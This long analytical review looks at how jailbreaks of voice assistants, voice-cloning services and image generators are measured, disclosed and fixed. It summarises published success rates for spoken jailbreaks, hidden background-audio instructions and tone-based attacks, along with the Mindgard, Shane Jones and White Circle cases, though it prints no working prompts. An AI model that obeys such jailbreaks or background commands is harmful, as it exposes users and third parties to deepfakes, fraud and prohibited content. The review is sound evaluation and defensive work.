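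Readers should then check who or what judged the pictures to be violations. If software did, the report should give its precision and recall on pictures from the same system. Chouldechova and colleagues recommend reporting a judge's errors for each system and attack method. A judge with 80% accuracy on two equally safe systems can still make one look worse. In their example, the measured rates were 46% and 60% when the true rate was 50% for both. Judgments from human reviewers outside the team who don't know which attack or product they are judging are better evidence than judgments from authors who do.

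Some disclosures don't need a success rate. As Chouldechova and colleagues point out, red-teamers often want only to prove that a failure is possible, and one confirmed picture is enough. BBC journalists confirmed Mindgard's ChatGPT finding this way, without measuring a rate. A rate is needed to support a claim that one product is safer than another or that a fix has worked.

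## What has been shown about voice assistants and voice cloning

Voice systems fail in three ways. An assistant may say something its developer prohibits, such as instructions for a crime. A system may imitate someone's voice without permission. An assistant may also act on speech its owner never meant as a command, such as a voice in the background. Researchers have mostly tested for prohibited speech, while campaign groups have mostly tested for cloning. Few public tests cover unintended commands to home assistants.

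### Assistants that say prohibited things

When a voice assistant produces prohibited speech, the model's safety training has failed, and so have any checks on its input and output. The victim may be the user, such as someone who asks about self-harm, or a third party whom the user then defrauds or attacks.

*Voice Jailbreak Attacks Against GPT-4o* (Shen, Wu and colleagues, May 2024) is the best-known early study. The researchers held about 1,000 conversations by hand with ChatGPT's voice mode, playing synthetic speech from a laptop to a phone. They used 30 questions, five from each of six categories that OpenAI prohibited, including fraud, hate speech and pornography. Two of the researchers judged whether each reply answered the question. Jailbreaks written for text chatbots and read aloud succeeded in 3.3% of attempts, while those designed for conversation succeeded in 77.8%.

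ChatGPT answered 23.3% of the questions when the researchers simply asked them, 3.3% when they used the old jailbreaks, and 77.8% when they used the new ones. Because the old jailbreaks made ChatGPT less likely to answer, the rise from 3.3% to 77.8% overstates how much the new ones helped. The old jailbreaks took almost three minutes to read aloud on average, and ChatGPT sometimes began replying before the recording had finished. The increase from 23.3% to 77.8% is still large, though each category contained only five questions.

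The study may have mostly measured a text model's guardrails, without testing a speech-to-speech model at all. The Decoder's *Creative stories can jailbreak ChatGPT voice, study finds* pointed out that OpenAI had not yet released GPT-4o's new audio features, so the app was probably still using its older voice mode, which worked from a transcript. The results fit this explanation, since plain questions had exactly the same success rate in all three synthetic voices that Shen and colleagues tried.

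In *Audio Is the Achilles' Heel*, presented at the computational linguistics conference NAACL, Yang, Qu and colleagues (2025) tested five models that accept audio. The open-source models failed on an average of 69.14% of harmful spoken questions. Gemini 1.5 Pro, a commercial Google model, failed on 70.67%, but only when the researchers used jailbreaks made for speech. The two rates reflect different problems because the open models mostly failed without any jailbreak.

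Newer models have since replaced the commercial systems in both studies. OpenAI introduced GPT-Realtime-2 for developers in May 2026 (OpenAI, *Advancing voice intelligence with new models in the API*, 2026) and GPT-Live for ChatGPT users in July.

Most early tests used synthetic voices speaking English. For *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) asked 52 researchers to record harmful statements in English, French, German, Italian or Spanish, and added a short written question to each recording. They tested eight models on 3,414 requests, including versions with the whole request in writing and only silence or noise as audio. None of the requests attempted a jailbreak. GPT-5.5 judged the replies from text, and its judgments agreed fairly closely with human labels on a sample of 250.

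The three commercial models gave unsafe answers to at most 3.1% of requests, while Voxtral, an open-weight model, did so for about a quarter. GPT-Realtime-2 was the safest overall, but 9.9% of its replies were harmless only because it had misunderstood the request. Savoldi and colleagues call such replies "safe by accident". A model that understood these requests might refuse or comply, so these replies are not evidence of a working guardrail. Across all eight models, the unsafe rate was 5.1% in English and 10.0% in the other languages. Nearly a third of the requests concerned stereotypes, so the unsafe rates do not measure prohibited content alone.

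Savoldi and colleagues also found that models were more likely to give unsafe or borderline answers when the harmful part was spoken. In *VoxSafeBench*, Wang, Liu and colleagues (2026) found almost no such difference when they gave eight model variants the same harmful requests as text and as speech, in English and Chinese. GPT-4o-Audio and all the open models refused more than 91%, and Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of the English text requests but 92.1% of the spoken ones. This comparison isolates the effect of speech better because only the medium changed, whereas the spoken version in *RedVox* also split the request between a recording and a written question. But Savoldi and colleagues also found that adding silence or noise to an identical written request raised Voxtral's rate of unsafe or borderline answers by up to 20 percentage points, which a change of wording can't explain.

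A model that refuses a plain request may still comply when jailbroken. Wang and colleagues found that persistent pressure over several turns brought refusal rates for text requests below 15% in most models, though refusal rates for speech held up somewhat better. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* reports that a defensive instruction cut the average jailbreak success rate across ten models from 24.5% to 6.4%, but refusals of harmless requests rose from 17.1% to 46.1%.

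### What is known about the assistants people use now

The most detailed public figures on GPT-Live come from its developer, OpenAI. The company compared it with its predecessor, Advanced Voice Mode, on two sets of difficult requests. One set came from recordings that users had agreed to share, and the other from synthetic speech based on OpenAI's policies. The maximum score is 1, and higher is better.

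| Category | Real recordings, old model | Real recordings, GPT-Live-1 | Synthetic speech, old model | Synthetic speech, GPT-Live-1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behaviour | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |

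GPT-Live-1 improved in every category on synthetic speech, but clearly in only two on real recordings. Its score for emotional reliance (users becoming dependent on the assistant) fell from 0.88 to 0.82, though OpenAI says the drop was not statistically significant. OpenAI warns that good results on synthetic requests may not carry over to real conversations, which tend to be longer and more ambiguous.

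The comparison also favours the new model because OpenAI built the set of real recordings around cases that the old model did not yet handle ideally. A new model would probably do better on such cases even if it were no safer overall. OpenAI doesn't say how many recordings there were or who or what judged the replies. It does say that the scores are not failure rates in ordinary use.

Independent tests of consumer products are scarce. *Risky AI* (Blachez, Chomnalez and Marchl, 2026) describes one by NewsGuard, a company that rates the reliability of news sources. NewsGuard tested ChatGPT Voice, Gemini Live and Amazon's Alexa+ for spoken misinformation, using 20 false claims about health, American politics, world news and foreign disinformation. Each product got 60 prompts, which raised each claim as a neutral question, as a question that assumed the claim was true, and as a request to present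 it as fact in a script.

Gemini Live repeated the falsehood in 14 cases (23%), ChatGPT Voice in 13 (22%) and Alexa+ in none. Most of the failures came from requests for scripts. NewsGuard's article gives inconsistent failure rates for these requests, with 45% for ChatGPT and 50% for Gemini in its opening and the reverse in its results. The Decoder's *ChatGPT and Gemini voice bots are easy to trick into spreading falsehoods* uses the figures from the results and gives 5% each for neutral questions. With 20 script requests per product, the two versions differ by one script for each product, and neither version supports a ranking of ChatGPT and Gemini.

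The gap between those two and Alexa+ is too large to be chance. Amazon credited its guardrails and its partnerships with news organisations for the result, and NewsGuard's main conclusion is that access to accurate news can prevent such failures. NewsGuard didn't test that explanation, and a product that refused everything would also have scored zero, because both refusals and corrections counted as passes. Some of the script requests included attempts to get around guardrails while others were apparently direct, so the audit mixes jailbreaks with missing guardrails. The people harmed would mostly be listeners who hear a realistic news bulletin without knowing its source.

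There is little public evidence on current assistants. NewsGuard's audit came out more than four months before GPT-Live, and the academic studies mostly tested models through developer services, which may lack the guardrails of the consumer apps. Savoldi and colleagues surveyed 38 speech models and found that only 11 had documented safety tests that specified the languages covered. Only three of those 11 models were tested in any language besides English.

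### Services that copy a voice without permission

The main guardrail in voice cloning is a check that the voice's owner has consented to the cloning. If this check fails, the victims are the person imitated and anyone who believes the imitation, neither of whom is normally a customer of the service.

By May 2024, Michigan Public's *It's quick and easy to clone famous politicians' voices, despite safeguards* had reported that popular tools let users imitate political leaders. The most useful test was Consumer Reports' *Do These 6 AI Voice Cloning Companies Do Enough to Prevent Misuse?*, which assessed Descript, ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT, Resemble AI and Speechify in March 2025. According to IT Brew's *Popular AI voice cloning softwares lack proper safeguards against misuse* (2025), the researchers tried to clone the voice of a Consumer Reports employee from existing audio. The employee could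 agree privately, leaving the services with no evidence of consent, so the researchers could test the consent checks without imitating an unwilling person.

ElevenLabs, Lovo, PlayHT and Speechify only asked users to tick a box or make a similar statement that they had the right to clone the voice. Axios' *AI voice-cloning scams* (2025) reports that these four had no technical means of confirming the speaker's consent. Resemble AI and Descript each had a check. NBC Miami reports that Consumer Reports easily got past Resemble AI's. NBC Miami calls Descript's "somewhat effective", but IT Brew reports that users could easily bypass it.

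Gradient Flow's *The Rise of Voice Cloning* lists the study's limitations, including the small sample, its reliance on information from the companies and the failure of some companies to respond. These would seriously weaken an estimate of how often cloning checks fail across the industry, but they matter less for the finding about the four companies, because any user could see that the only barrier was a checkbox. In the terms used for Grok, these services lacked a guardrail, so users needed no jailbreak. The finding is now 19 months old, and the companies may have changed their checks since.

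Checking customers' identities could at least help investigators after a fraud. But Consumer Reports told a Senate subcommittee in May 2025 that many of the six services did not collect identifying information either. It later sent the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the American consumer protection agency, a petition with more than 75,000 signatures, according to Consumer Reports' *More than 75,000 consumers urge FTC to crack down on AI voice*.

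The newest public challenge is a complaint about Speechify alone, which the Consumer Federation of America (2026) filed with the FTC and state attorneys general on 27 July 2026, working with law students at the University of California, Los Angeles. It alleges that Speechify makes convincing impersonations remarkably easy and has virtually no meaningful safeguards against fraud. These allegations come from a campaign group and are not regulatory findings. *Speechify’s Unfair and Deceptive Practices* (2026), the Consumer Federation of America's one-page summary, describes how a user makes a clone. This description gives fraudsters little help if the safeguards really are missing.

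The same summary cites FTC data showing that Americans reported losing $3.5 billion to impersonation scams in 2025, three times as much as in 2020. People aged 60 and over lost $445 million in 2024. Cloned voices could add to these losses, but the totals cover all impersonation scams, including those that involve no AI, so they don't measure how much harm voice cloning has caused.

Cloning has also become fast enough for live conversation. In a letter to ElevenLabs dated 16 April 2026, the US Congress's Joint Economic Committee (2026) cited research finding that people with limited technical skill could get real-time cloning tools. It also cited a March 2025 study that found people were poor at recognising cloned voices. A live clone can answer questions, so a worried parent who questions the caller to test them may end up more convinced that the call is genuine.

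A general assistant could also imitate someone it shouldn't. OpenAI's red-teamers found that GPT-Live followed the policy on impersonation by default, even before they had focused on mitigations for other risks. That is reassuring, but no one has published an independent measurement of GPT-Live's impersonation guardrails.

### Assistants that obey the wrong voice

A voice assistant picks up every sound in a room, so it must determine which speech is meant for it and whether the speaker is allowed to give the command. Its guardrail against unintended commands is to separate the owner's instructions from everything else. Failures mostly harm the owner, whose data, money or devices the assistant may control, even though the owner may have said nothing.

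Shen and colleagues noted in 2024 that researchers had already attacked earlier voice assistants with commands people couldn't hear. Their paper left such attacks on newer models for later work. *Audio Jailbreaks in Large Audio-Language Models* adds that attacks are more serious when an assistant can use other software, because a successful attack can then cause an action as well as a bad answer.

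Wang and colleagues provide the clearest measurement on recent commercial models. They played each model a harmless request with an unsafe instruction in the background, and tested whether the model handled the same instruction safely when it was played alone. Of Gemini 3 Pro's unsafe answers to the combined audio, 62.0% involved instructions that it had handled safely alone. The figure was 66.7% for GPT-4o-Audio and at least 46.8% for every model tested.

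These figures exclude all cases in which the model ignored the background voice, so they are not success rates. Gemini 3 Pro's 62.0%, for example, does not mean that it obeyed 62.0% of hidden instructions. Kimi-Audio, an open model, gave unsafe answers in only 5.1% of the English tests, but all of those involved instructions it would otherwise have handled safely. The results show that overlapping speech can defeat a guardrail that works on the same words alone, but not how often this would happen in a kitchen with the radio on. The test measured unsafe answers, not actions such as unlocking a door or sending money.

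*Hijacking Large Audio-Language Models via Context-Agnostic and Imperceptible Auditory Prompt Injection* (2026) reports tests of hidden audio commands on what it calls commercial voice agents, with three language models as judges. The agents it names are versions of Phi-4-Multimodal and Voxtral, which are also available as open models, so the tests provide little evidence about ChatGPT or Alexa.

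*Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* (2026) found that jailbreak recordings still worked when played through the air, but less often than when the researchers fed the file directly to the model. The paper reports this as a pilot result because complete counts were unavailable. A study that uses only direct input may therefore overstate the danger from a nearby loudspeaker, though it may be a fair test of an uploaded recording.

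In a related failure, the assistant obeys a stranger who speaks to it openly but has no right to what they ask for. *Aegis* (2026) tested voice agents built on seven models for this and similar weaknesses. In one set of tests, attempts to defeat authentication succeeded 13.6% to 22.0% of the time, depending on the model, and attempts to extract private data succeeded 9.8% to 30.2% of the time. Attempts to waste the agent's resources succeeded most often, at 37.0% to 73.6%. The models included GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, both since succeeded by newer models. An automated judge scored the conversations from transcripts, so it could detect an impostor only from the words.

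### What a transcript leaves out

Scoring transcripts takes few resources and works well enough for detecting prohibited words. Savoldi and colleagues chose it because judges that evaluate audio directly are still less reliable. But some of the most important failures don't appear in the transcript.

Wang and colleagues wrote requests that were harmless coming from an ordinary adult in a quiet room, then changed only the sound. A child might ask how to use a power drill, or someone with slurred speech might ask about starting a car. The researchers reminded each model beforehand that the speaker and surroundings could matter. The table shows how often two models ignored the sound and answered as usual. The last column shows the best result from text models that received the same information in writing.

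| What the audio revealed | GPT-4o-Audio | Gemini 3 Pro | Text model, told in writing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The speaker is a child | 100.0% | 59.5% | 7.5% |
| The speaker is angry | 91.3% | 60.0% | 11.2% |
| The speaker's speech is slurred | 94.9% | 23.5% | 0.0% |
| A child is listening | 97.5% | 51.0% | 0.5% |

The models usually recognised the sound when the researchers asked about it directly, so poor audio recognition is not the main explanation. They seem to have learned that a child should get a different answer, and to detect that the speaker is a child, without combining the two. Gemini 3 Pro did much better with private matters, answering as usual in only 5.8% of cases where other people were within earshot, compared with 91.5% for GPT-4o-Audio. A judge who read only the transcripts would have passed nearly all of these replies.

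*Safety for Whom?* (2026) tested assistants that answer spoken questions about video from a wearable camera. It put the same 290 questions in five synthetic voices, two of them children's. The rate of unsafe answers differed by at most 3.8 percentage points, which is within the margin of error. This could mean that the assistants treat everyone equally well, but the same result would be expected if they took no notice of a child's voice.

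A speaker's tone can affect whether a voice jailbreak works, even when the speaker's identity doesn't. *Prosody-driven Jailbreaks in Audio LLMs* varied the delivery of spoken harmful requests while keeping the words the same. GPT-4o gave harmful answers in 15 of 95 cases (about 16%), against roughly 2% for comparison recordings with the same transcript. In a small check with human speech, three people recorded 20 prompts each, and two styles of delivery succeeded in 25 of 60 and 19 of 60 recordings. The paper notes that the 60 recordings in each style are not independent tests, because they share speakers and prompts.

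Most researchers use synthetic speech because it lets them change one feature at a time. *Evaluation of Audio Language Models for Fairness, Safety, and Security* (2026) goes further and uses a single synthetic speaker for all its safety tests, so differences in voice can't affect the results. As a result, it can't detect a guardrail that works for one kind of speaker and fails for another. It does check whether the model understood each request before scoring the reply, which avoids crediting a model for being "safe by accident".

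Synthetic speech may be a reasonable substitute for human recordings, at least for some purposes. When Wang and colleagues repeated some tests with human recordings, the models still did badly. The share of replies that took account of a speaker's anger rose from 5.5% to 8.5%, and the share that took account of a listening child rose from 19.2% to 21.6%. Quality control introduced a less obvious bias, because a filter meant to ensure clear speech can remove some of the speakers an assistant is most likely to misunderstand. The team discarded clips that software transcribed incorrectly, which removed 9.2% of the African English clips and 6.8% of the Indian English ones, but at most 5.3% for any Chinese variety.

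### When the recording is the jailbreak

A researcher who finds an image jailbreak can usually publish a masked picture and withhold the prompt. It is harder to separate the evidence from the attack in a voice jailbreak. If a request succeeds because of how it is spoken, the transcript is harmless, but anyone who downloads the recording can replay the attack on the same assistant. Distorting the recording might make it safe to release, but would also remove what other researchers need to check.

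Shen and colleagues told OpenAI about their jailbreaks before publishing them in full, with code and data. They argued that the methods were simple enough for attackers to discover anyway. That argument is reasonable for spoken words that anyone could think of, but much weaker for a recording made with specialist software.

A recording can do harm even if it isn't a jailbreak. NewsGuard invited readers to listen to false news bulletins that the assistants had produced. Its article corrected each claim, but someone could share a clip without the correction. A sample of a cloned voice raises the same problem, and it also imitates a real person every time someone plays it. Publishing the false claim or the name of the cloning service, with a count of successes, would convey most of the finding without giving people a clip to share.

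Human recordings also expose the research participants. Only half of the *RedVox* participants agreed to the public release of their recordings. In a questionnaire, 61.5% said they would be uncomfortable releasing recordings of themselves saying harmful things. 43.6% feared being identified, and another 17.9% said they probably had that fear. More than half felt more responsible for a harmful request when they spoke it than when they wrote it. The participants were speech and AI safety researchers who understood the purpose of the research, so members of the public might be even more reluctant.

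The releasable part of the collection, which had only half the voices, ranked the models almost identically to the full collection, with a correlation of 0.98. Savoldi and colleagues released that part under an access agreement. They would have preferred to keep the recordings private and run a service that tested models submitted by developers, but they had no long-term funding for one.

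## Do developers fix what is disclosed, and do the fixes last?

Developers act on disclosures, though sometimes only after a journalist contacts them. The evidence that their fixes last is much weaker. In the best-documented case, the security firm Mindgard said it got past OpenAI's fixes for two weaknesses. In White Circle's tests, newer image models from OpenAI and Google did worse than the models they replaced.

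### What counts as a fix

A developer's announced fix may block only the reported input, or it may close the whole class of weakness, so that other inputs exploiting the same fault also fail. People who could appear in a fake nude also need the weakness to stay closed in the next model. Each of these three outcomes needs different evidence.

To check that a developer has blocked an input, testers have to repeat it many times, because results vary between tries. If the input still works with probability q on each try, the chance of n refusals in a row is (1 − q)ⁿ. At the usual 95% confidence level, ten straight refusals are compatible with a success rate as high as 26%, and ruling out a rate above 1% takes about 300 straight refusals.

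Testers also have to try every route to the model, because a fix that exists only in the consumer app leaves the developer service open. AI or Not's *92% of Leading AI Image Generation Models Generate Fake Government IDs* (2026) reports that ChatGPT and Recraft v4, another image generator, refused to make fake identity documents for children in their consumer apps but made them through their developer services. AI or Not sells tools for detecting AI-generated content, and its headline is wrong, since the 92% is 69 of 75 attempts, not a share of models.

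To show that a fix has closed a class of weaknesses, testers need to run inputs the developer hasn't seen, with the same number of tries before and after the fix. They also need a good enough attack method. On White Circle's local test system, Kharlapenko and colleagues trained two older attack tools against a permissive filter, and 8.3% and 13.0% of the tools' pictures broke the rules. Neither tool got anything past a strict version of the filter, so a tester who stopped there would have declared the weakness closed. But White Circle's own software succeeded on about 5% of prompts under the strict filter.

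A developer can also appear to fix a class of jailbreaks by blocking a whole subject. In *Possible regression in IMAGE_SAFETY filtering for Nano Banana Pro*, a post on Google's developer forum, someone in the lingerie trade complained that the image generator had suddenly started rejecting the kind of product pictures it had made for months. One complaint isn't enough to establish why this happened or whether Google was responding to a disclosure. But an overly broad fix would look much like this to a customer, and commercial pressure might then lead the developer to loosen it.

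To find out whether a weakness stays fixed, testers need to run the old tests on the new model and then search for new attacks with the same budget. Some guardrails, such as a filter outside the image model, can carry over from one model to the next. OpenAI (2026) built the safety layers for Images 2.0 on the same foundations as those for Images 1.5 and did the same for Images 2.5, adding safeguards each time. A fix made by training the model is less certain to last, because the developer may have to repeat the training and check that it worked. Even a filter that carries over unchanged may have to screen pictures that the older model couldn't make.

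### Mindgard's reports on ChatGPT and Grok

Mindgard reported two weaknesses in ChatGPT in 2026 and later said the second also affected Grok. The details come from its February advisory, its July post *ChatGPT Produces Snuff, Grok Produces Penthouse*, Axios, and a BBC report republished by Capital FM.

| Date in 2026 | What happened | What people outside Mindgard saw |
|---|---|---|
| 1 January to 19 February | Mindgard found, reported and published a way to make sexualised ChatGPT images of real and invented people | The advisory |
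| Between February and June | OpenAI said it had fixed this, and Mindgard said another method still worked | The BBC saw one new image |
| May | Mindgard reported a second weakness, which produced violent and sexual images, and got an automated reply | The BBC saw how the prompt worked and some of the images |
| By 18 June | The BBC contacted OpenAI, which added safeguards, and Mindgard said small changes got around them | OpenAI's statement and a redacted image supplied by Mindgard |
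| 12 June | Mindgard reported the weakness in Grok and got an automated reply | Nothing beyond Mindgard's timeline |
| 14 July | Mindgard published its Grok findings | Axios saw the prompt and a video, but Grok refused Axios's own attempts |

Both companies may be right about the first weakness. OpenAI could have blocked the method in the report without fixing the broader weakness, so that a different method still produced nude images of real people. The BBC paraphrases OpenAI's claim but doesn't say when OpenAI made the fix or what it changed. It also doesn't say whether its journalists watched Mindgard make the new image. The evidence that the weakness survived is therefore mainly Mindgard's account and one image.

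The evidence for the second weakness is better. BBC journalists saw how Mindgard prompted the chatbot, then running OpenAI's GPT-5.4 model, and looked at several results, including one of a young woman tied up and gagged. The people pictured were adults generated by AI. OpenAI didn't dispute the finding and said it had "introduced additional safeguards against this type of prompt."

There is less evidence about the fix. A caption in Graphic Online's copy of the BBC report says that Mindgard made one of the redacted images after OpenAI said it had addressed the prompt. This supports Mindgard's claim that the safeguards were incomplete, but one image can't show how much the fix helped, and nobody published how many attempts it took before or after. The prompt might have gone from working nine times in ten to once in fifty, which would be real progress, or it might still work nine times in ten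 with a word changed, which would mean the fix achieved almost nothing.

Timing makes this harder to judge, because the BBC understood that OpenAI was still rolling out protections when the story appeared, so Mindgard may have tested an unfinished fix. In July, Mindgard wrote that its follow-up audit had found the same behaviour after only minor changes to the prompt. It didn't date that audit, which may have been the one the BBC had already described. Mindgard guessed that OpenAI had added a simple classifier without changing the model's tendency to produce such pictures. It can't see OpenAI's filters, but a narrow classifier would explain why the original prompt failed and close variations worked.

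It is also not certain that the BBC caused the fix. According to the BBC report, Mindgard believed OpenAI had tried to block the prompt before the BBC got in touch. OpenAI said it acted after "investigating this trend", and the prompt was a variation on one already popular online, so its staff might have noticed it without either Mindgard or the BBC. The sequence still suggests that a call from a large broadcaster got more attention than a report from a small security firm. Popular prompts aren't always blocked quickly, though. In an audit published on 2 June, AI or Not produced fake documents using prompts that had been circulating on X since 29 April.

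Grok's developer, which Axios calls SpaceXAI, had 32 days between Mindgard's report and publication. Mindgard told Axios that the prompt had still worked the previous weekend, and shared a video as evidence. When Axios tried the prompt, Grok repeatedly refused it. Mindgard replied that repeated attempts can eventually succeed. That is plausible, because if the prompt worked on 5% of tries, someone making ten tries would get only refusals about 60% of the time. But SpaceXAI, which didn't respond to Axios's request for comment, may also have quietly blocked the prompt after the video was made. Because Mindgard gave no success rate, refusals alone can't show that the prompt had stopped working.

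It is also unclear how much of this SpaceXAI would want to fix. Its terms of service warn users that suggestive prompts may lead to sexual or violent responses, and some of the Grok pictures were nudes of invented women. Peter Garraghan, Mindgard's founder, told Axios that someone could adapt the technique to make deepfakes of real people. That would be a much more serious failure, but neither Axios nor Mindgard's post describes testing this on Grok.

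Mindgard's July post also says the prompt works on "a variety of other models" but doesn't name them. The developers of those models can't tell from the post whether they have anything to fix, and nobody else can check later whether they fixed it.

### Shane Jones and Microsoft's image generator

An employee can have more trouble than an outside firm getting a company to accept that anything needs fixing. Shane Jones, an engineering manager at Microsoft, reported in December 2023 that he had found a way past the guardrails of DALL·E 3, the OpenAI model behind Microsoft's own image tool. By his account, Microsoft told him to take the problem to OpenAI. He then published an open letter asking OpenAI to withdraw the model, and Microsoft's lawyers told him to delete the letter. He did, but in January 2024 he wrote to members of Congress and the attorney general of Washington state.

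Microsoft told the news site GeekWire that it had investigated and that Jones's techniques did not bypass the safety filters in any of its image products. OpenAI also said the technique didn't get past its safety systems. Neither company published its tests, and Jones didn't publish his method, so outsiders could not tell who was right. Jones may have got past one layer of protection before a later one caught the result. A company could then honestly say its guardrails had worked, even if Jones had found a flaw that he might reasonably want fixed.

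The same month, fake nude images of Taylor Swift spread widely on X. Michigan Public (2024), citing 404 Media, reports that Microsoft afterwards added safeguards to its image generator. Jones presented the episode as an example of the abuse he had warned about, but that doesn't show that the people who made the images used the weakness he had found. It is also unclear whether his warning or the outcry over Swift prompted the new safeguards.

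In March 2024 Jones complained to the Federal Trade Commission and Microsoft's board that the tool, by then called Copilot Designer, produced violent and sexualised pictures in response to fairly ordinary requests. The complaint was mostly about missing guardrails, which journalists could check more easily than a secret bypass, and CNBC got similar results when it tried the tool. Microsoft said it had internal channels for such concerns and encouraged employees to use them. Within days, CNBC retested the tool and found that Microsoft had blocked several of the terms in its story, but that other terms still produced gory pictures.

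### Newer models that were easier to bypass

White Circle's tests of newer models also address whether protection at least holds steady when a developer replaces a model. EURweb, drawing on a Startup Fortune report, gives success rates for prompts that White Circle's software wrote to obtain nudity. Each prompt again got three tries, so three divided by the success rate is roughly how many pictures an attacker would have to request per successful prompt, once the software had found approaches that worked.

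| Developer | Older model | Newer model | Pictures requested per successful prompt, older and newer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Google | Nano Banana 2, 9.5% | Nano Banana 2.1, 20.7% | 32 and 14 |
| OpenAI | GPT-Image-2, 3.3% | GPT-Image-2.5-Flare, 7.8% | 91 and 38 |

Both success rates more than doubled. If the new tests were about as large as the original ones, chance in the choice of prompts is unlikely to explain increases this big. White Circle offered two possible explanations, which Watson describes as unproven. A more capable model may be better at following unusual instructions, including harmful ones, or the developers may have prioritized new abilities over securing them.

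The image model may have become more likely to produce nudity. The developer may have loosened a filter, perhaps because customers complained about refusals. A filter may also have become less accurate if the new model's pictures look different from those it was trained on. Outsiders can't tell from the numbers which of these happened, because each product combines an image model with several filters and only the final output is visible.

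The tests may also have changed along with the models. The rates for the two older models match those White Circle's staff confirmed by looking at the pictures. EURweb says the researchers judged the pictures with criteria "calibrated against human reviewers", which could describe an automated judge working alone. If the newer rates came from the judge alone, they should be compared with the judge's own rates for the older models, which Kharlapenko and colleagues put at 15.8% for Nano Banana 2 and 5.1% for GPT-Image-2. The newer models would still look worse, but their rates would be about a third higher than Nano Banana 2's and about half higher than GPT-Image-2's, instead of more than double.

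The amount of searching also matters. In White Circle's original study, the success rate rose by a factor of 1.7 to 2.6 between the first stage, when the software was still looking for approaches, and the second, when it used only the best ones. That increase is about as large as the difference between the old and new models. Kharlapenko and colleagues found that approaches discovered on one model could give the search a head start on another. If White Circle began its new tests with approaches from the old ones, some of the increase from the old models to the new could come from a better attack rather than a weaker guardrail.

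In OpenAI's own September tests, by contrast, both Images 2.5 models let through slightly fewer violating pictures than Images 2.0, although the differences weren't statistically significant. These results and White Circle's can both be correct because the tests differed. OpenAI used prompts prepared in advance and counted several kinds of prohibited content, while White Circle's software adapted its prompts to each model and looked only for nudity. A model can do well on prompts its developer already knows about while new jailbreaks become easier to find. White Circle's figure also covers only Flare, one of the two Images 2.5 models, so it may not apply to the other, Sunburst.

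To find the cause, someone would have to change one component at a time. OpenAI could run the same prompts through the old and new image models with identical filters, then keep the model fixed and change the filters. It already has the means to do this, since its April card for Images 2.0 reported how many violating pictures each layer caught. According to Infobae, White Circle wants developers to repeat the tests with its attack software, and both companies could do so while able to see the filters.

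Even a confirmed increase would not show that a particular fix had failed, because White Circle hasn't said whether OpenAI or Google received the inputs that worked on the older models. The companies may never have tried to fix those weaknesses. The tests are better evidence that a new release isn't automatically better protected, so a customer who relied on last year's results could be badly misled.

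### Is there a fix that held?

It is hard to find a disclosure followed by a fix that held under thorough retesting. The nearest example among image generators involves SneakyPrompt, an attack tool that researchers at Johns Hopkins and Duke universities developed in 2023. They told OpenAI that the tool could get prohibited pictures from DALL·E 2. In November 2023, MIT Technology Review reported that their prompts no longer worked on DALL·E 2, though Stable Diffusion 1.4, an open-weight model that people had already downloaded, remained vulnerable.

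Nearly three years later, Kharlapenko and colleagues reran SneakyPrompt and two other older methods on DALL·E 3, and all three scored zero. This is consistent with a lasting fix but doesn't prove one, because OpenAI had replaced DALL·E 2 with a different model, which may never have had the weakness. Nobody seems to have tested the rebuilt tool on DALL·E 2, which would have shown whether OpenAI had blocked the whole class of attacks or only the reported prompts.

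Kharlapenko and colleagues also write that human-written prompts that once worked are "often patched out" of commercial systems. Their own tests showed that old prompts tend to fail, but they have no record of what the developers changed or why. A prompt can stop working because a developer blocked it, because a new model interprets it differently or because a filter became stricter overall. Only the first is a response to disclosure, and someone typing the prompt can't tell which happened.

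When a developer retires a model, as OpenAI did with DALL·E 3, nobody can exploit its weaknesses on the developer's own service, but researchers can no longer retest it. To find out whether a weakness has survived, they must run the same test on the replacement, where the original input may fail for reasons unrelated to any fix.

A convincing record would need little more than Mindgard and OpenAI already have. OpenAI could publish the date of each fix and the layer it changed. Mindgard could keep a set of variations it never sends to OpenAI, run them 300 times before and after the fix, and repeat the test when the next model comes out. It would also have to run ordinary requests on the same subjects, so a filter that blocked everything wouldn't pass. It could publish all the counts without releasing the prompts.

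## Do people who misuse these systems learn from researchers?

In the best-documented cases, people who made abusive pictures with commercial image generators learned their methods from each other or by experimenting. No public account of these cases traces a method to a research paper. But few people record where they learned a method, and nobody appears to have measured how often published jailbreaks of image or voice systems reach people who misuse those systems.

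If misusers learn from published research, their attempts should come after the papers and resemble the attacks described in them. Methods that misusers find themselves should circulate before any paper describes them, or without one. This is hard to test because one person can read a paper and post what worked, and hundreds of others can copy the post without knowing about the paper. Researchers also take methods from users, as Mindgard and AI or Not did when they started from prompts that people were already sharing online. When a disclosure resembles what misusers do, readers need the dates of both to tell who copied whom.

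### Where the methods came from in three cases

In December 2025, WIRED reported that people were using Google's and OpenAI's chatbots to turn photographs of clothed women into bikini pictures, often without the women's consent. *Tech users exploit Google, OpenAI AI to create bikini deepfakes* (Mwende, 2025) describes a Reddit thread from that report in which users exchanged prompts and techniques. The *Oversight Letter on NCII Deepfakes on Social Media* (Office of Senator Schiff, 2026) recounts how one user in a community devoted to evading AI safeguards asked for such a picture, and another promptly made and shared it. Reddit later removed the community.

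Members therefore got the methods directly from other users, though neither account shows where those users had got them. The thread's title described making sexual images with Gemini as "so easy", so some members may not have needed a jailbreak. When Reddit removed the community, it also took down dated posts that could have shown where each tip first appeared.

The fake nudes of Taylor Swift that spread on X in January 2024 also came from online groups. The research firm Graphika traced them to the anonymous message board 4chan, where users had made a game of getting past the safeguards of commercial image generators and encouraged each other to find new tricks. SneakyPrompt, the automated attack on DALL·E 2 and Stable Diffusion, was already public by then, so research could have had some influence. That seems unlikely, though, because the users were competing to come up with tricks themselves.

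Shane Jones reported a weakness at Microsoft a month before the Swift images were made, but he never published it. If the people who made the images used that weakness, they found it without his help, and keeping it private did not protect anyone.

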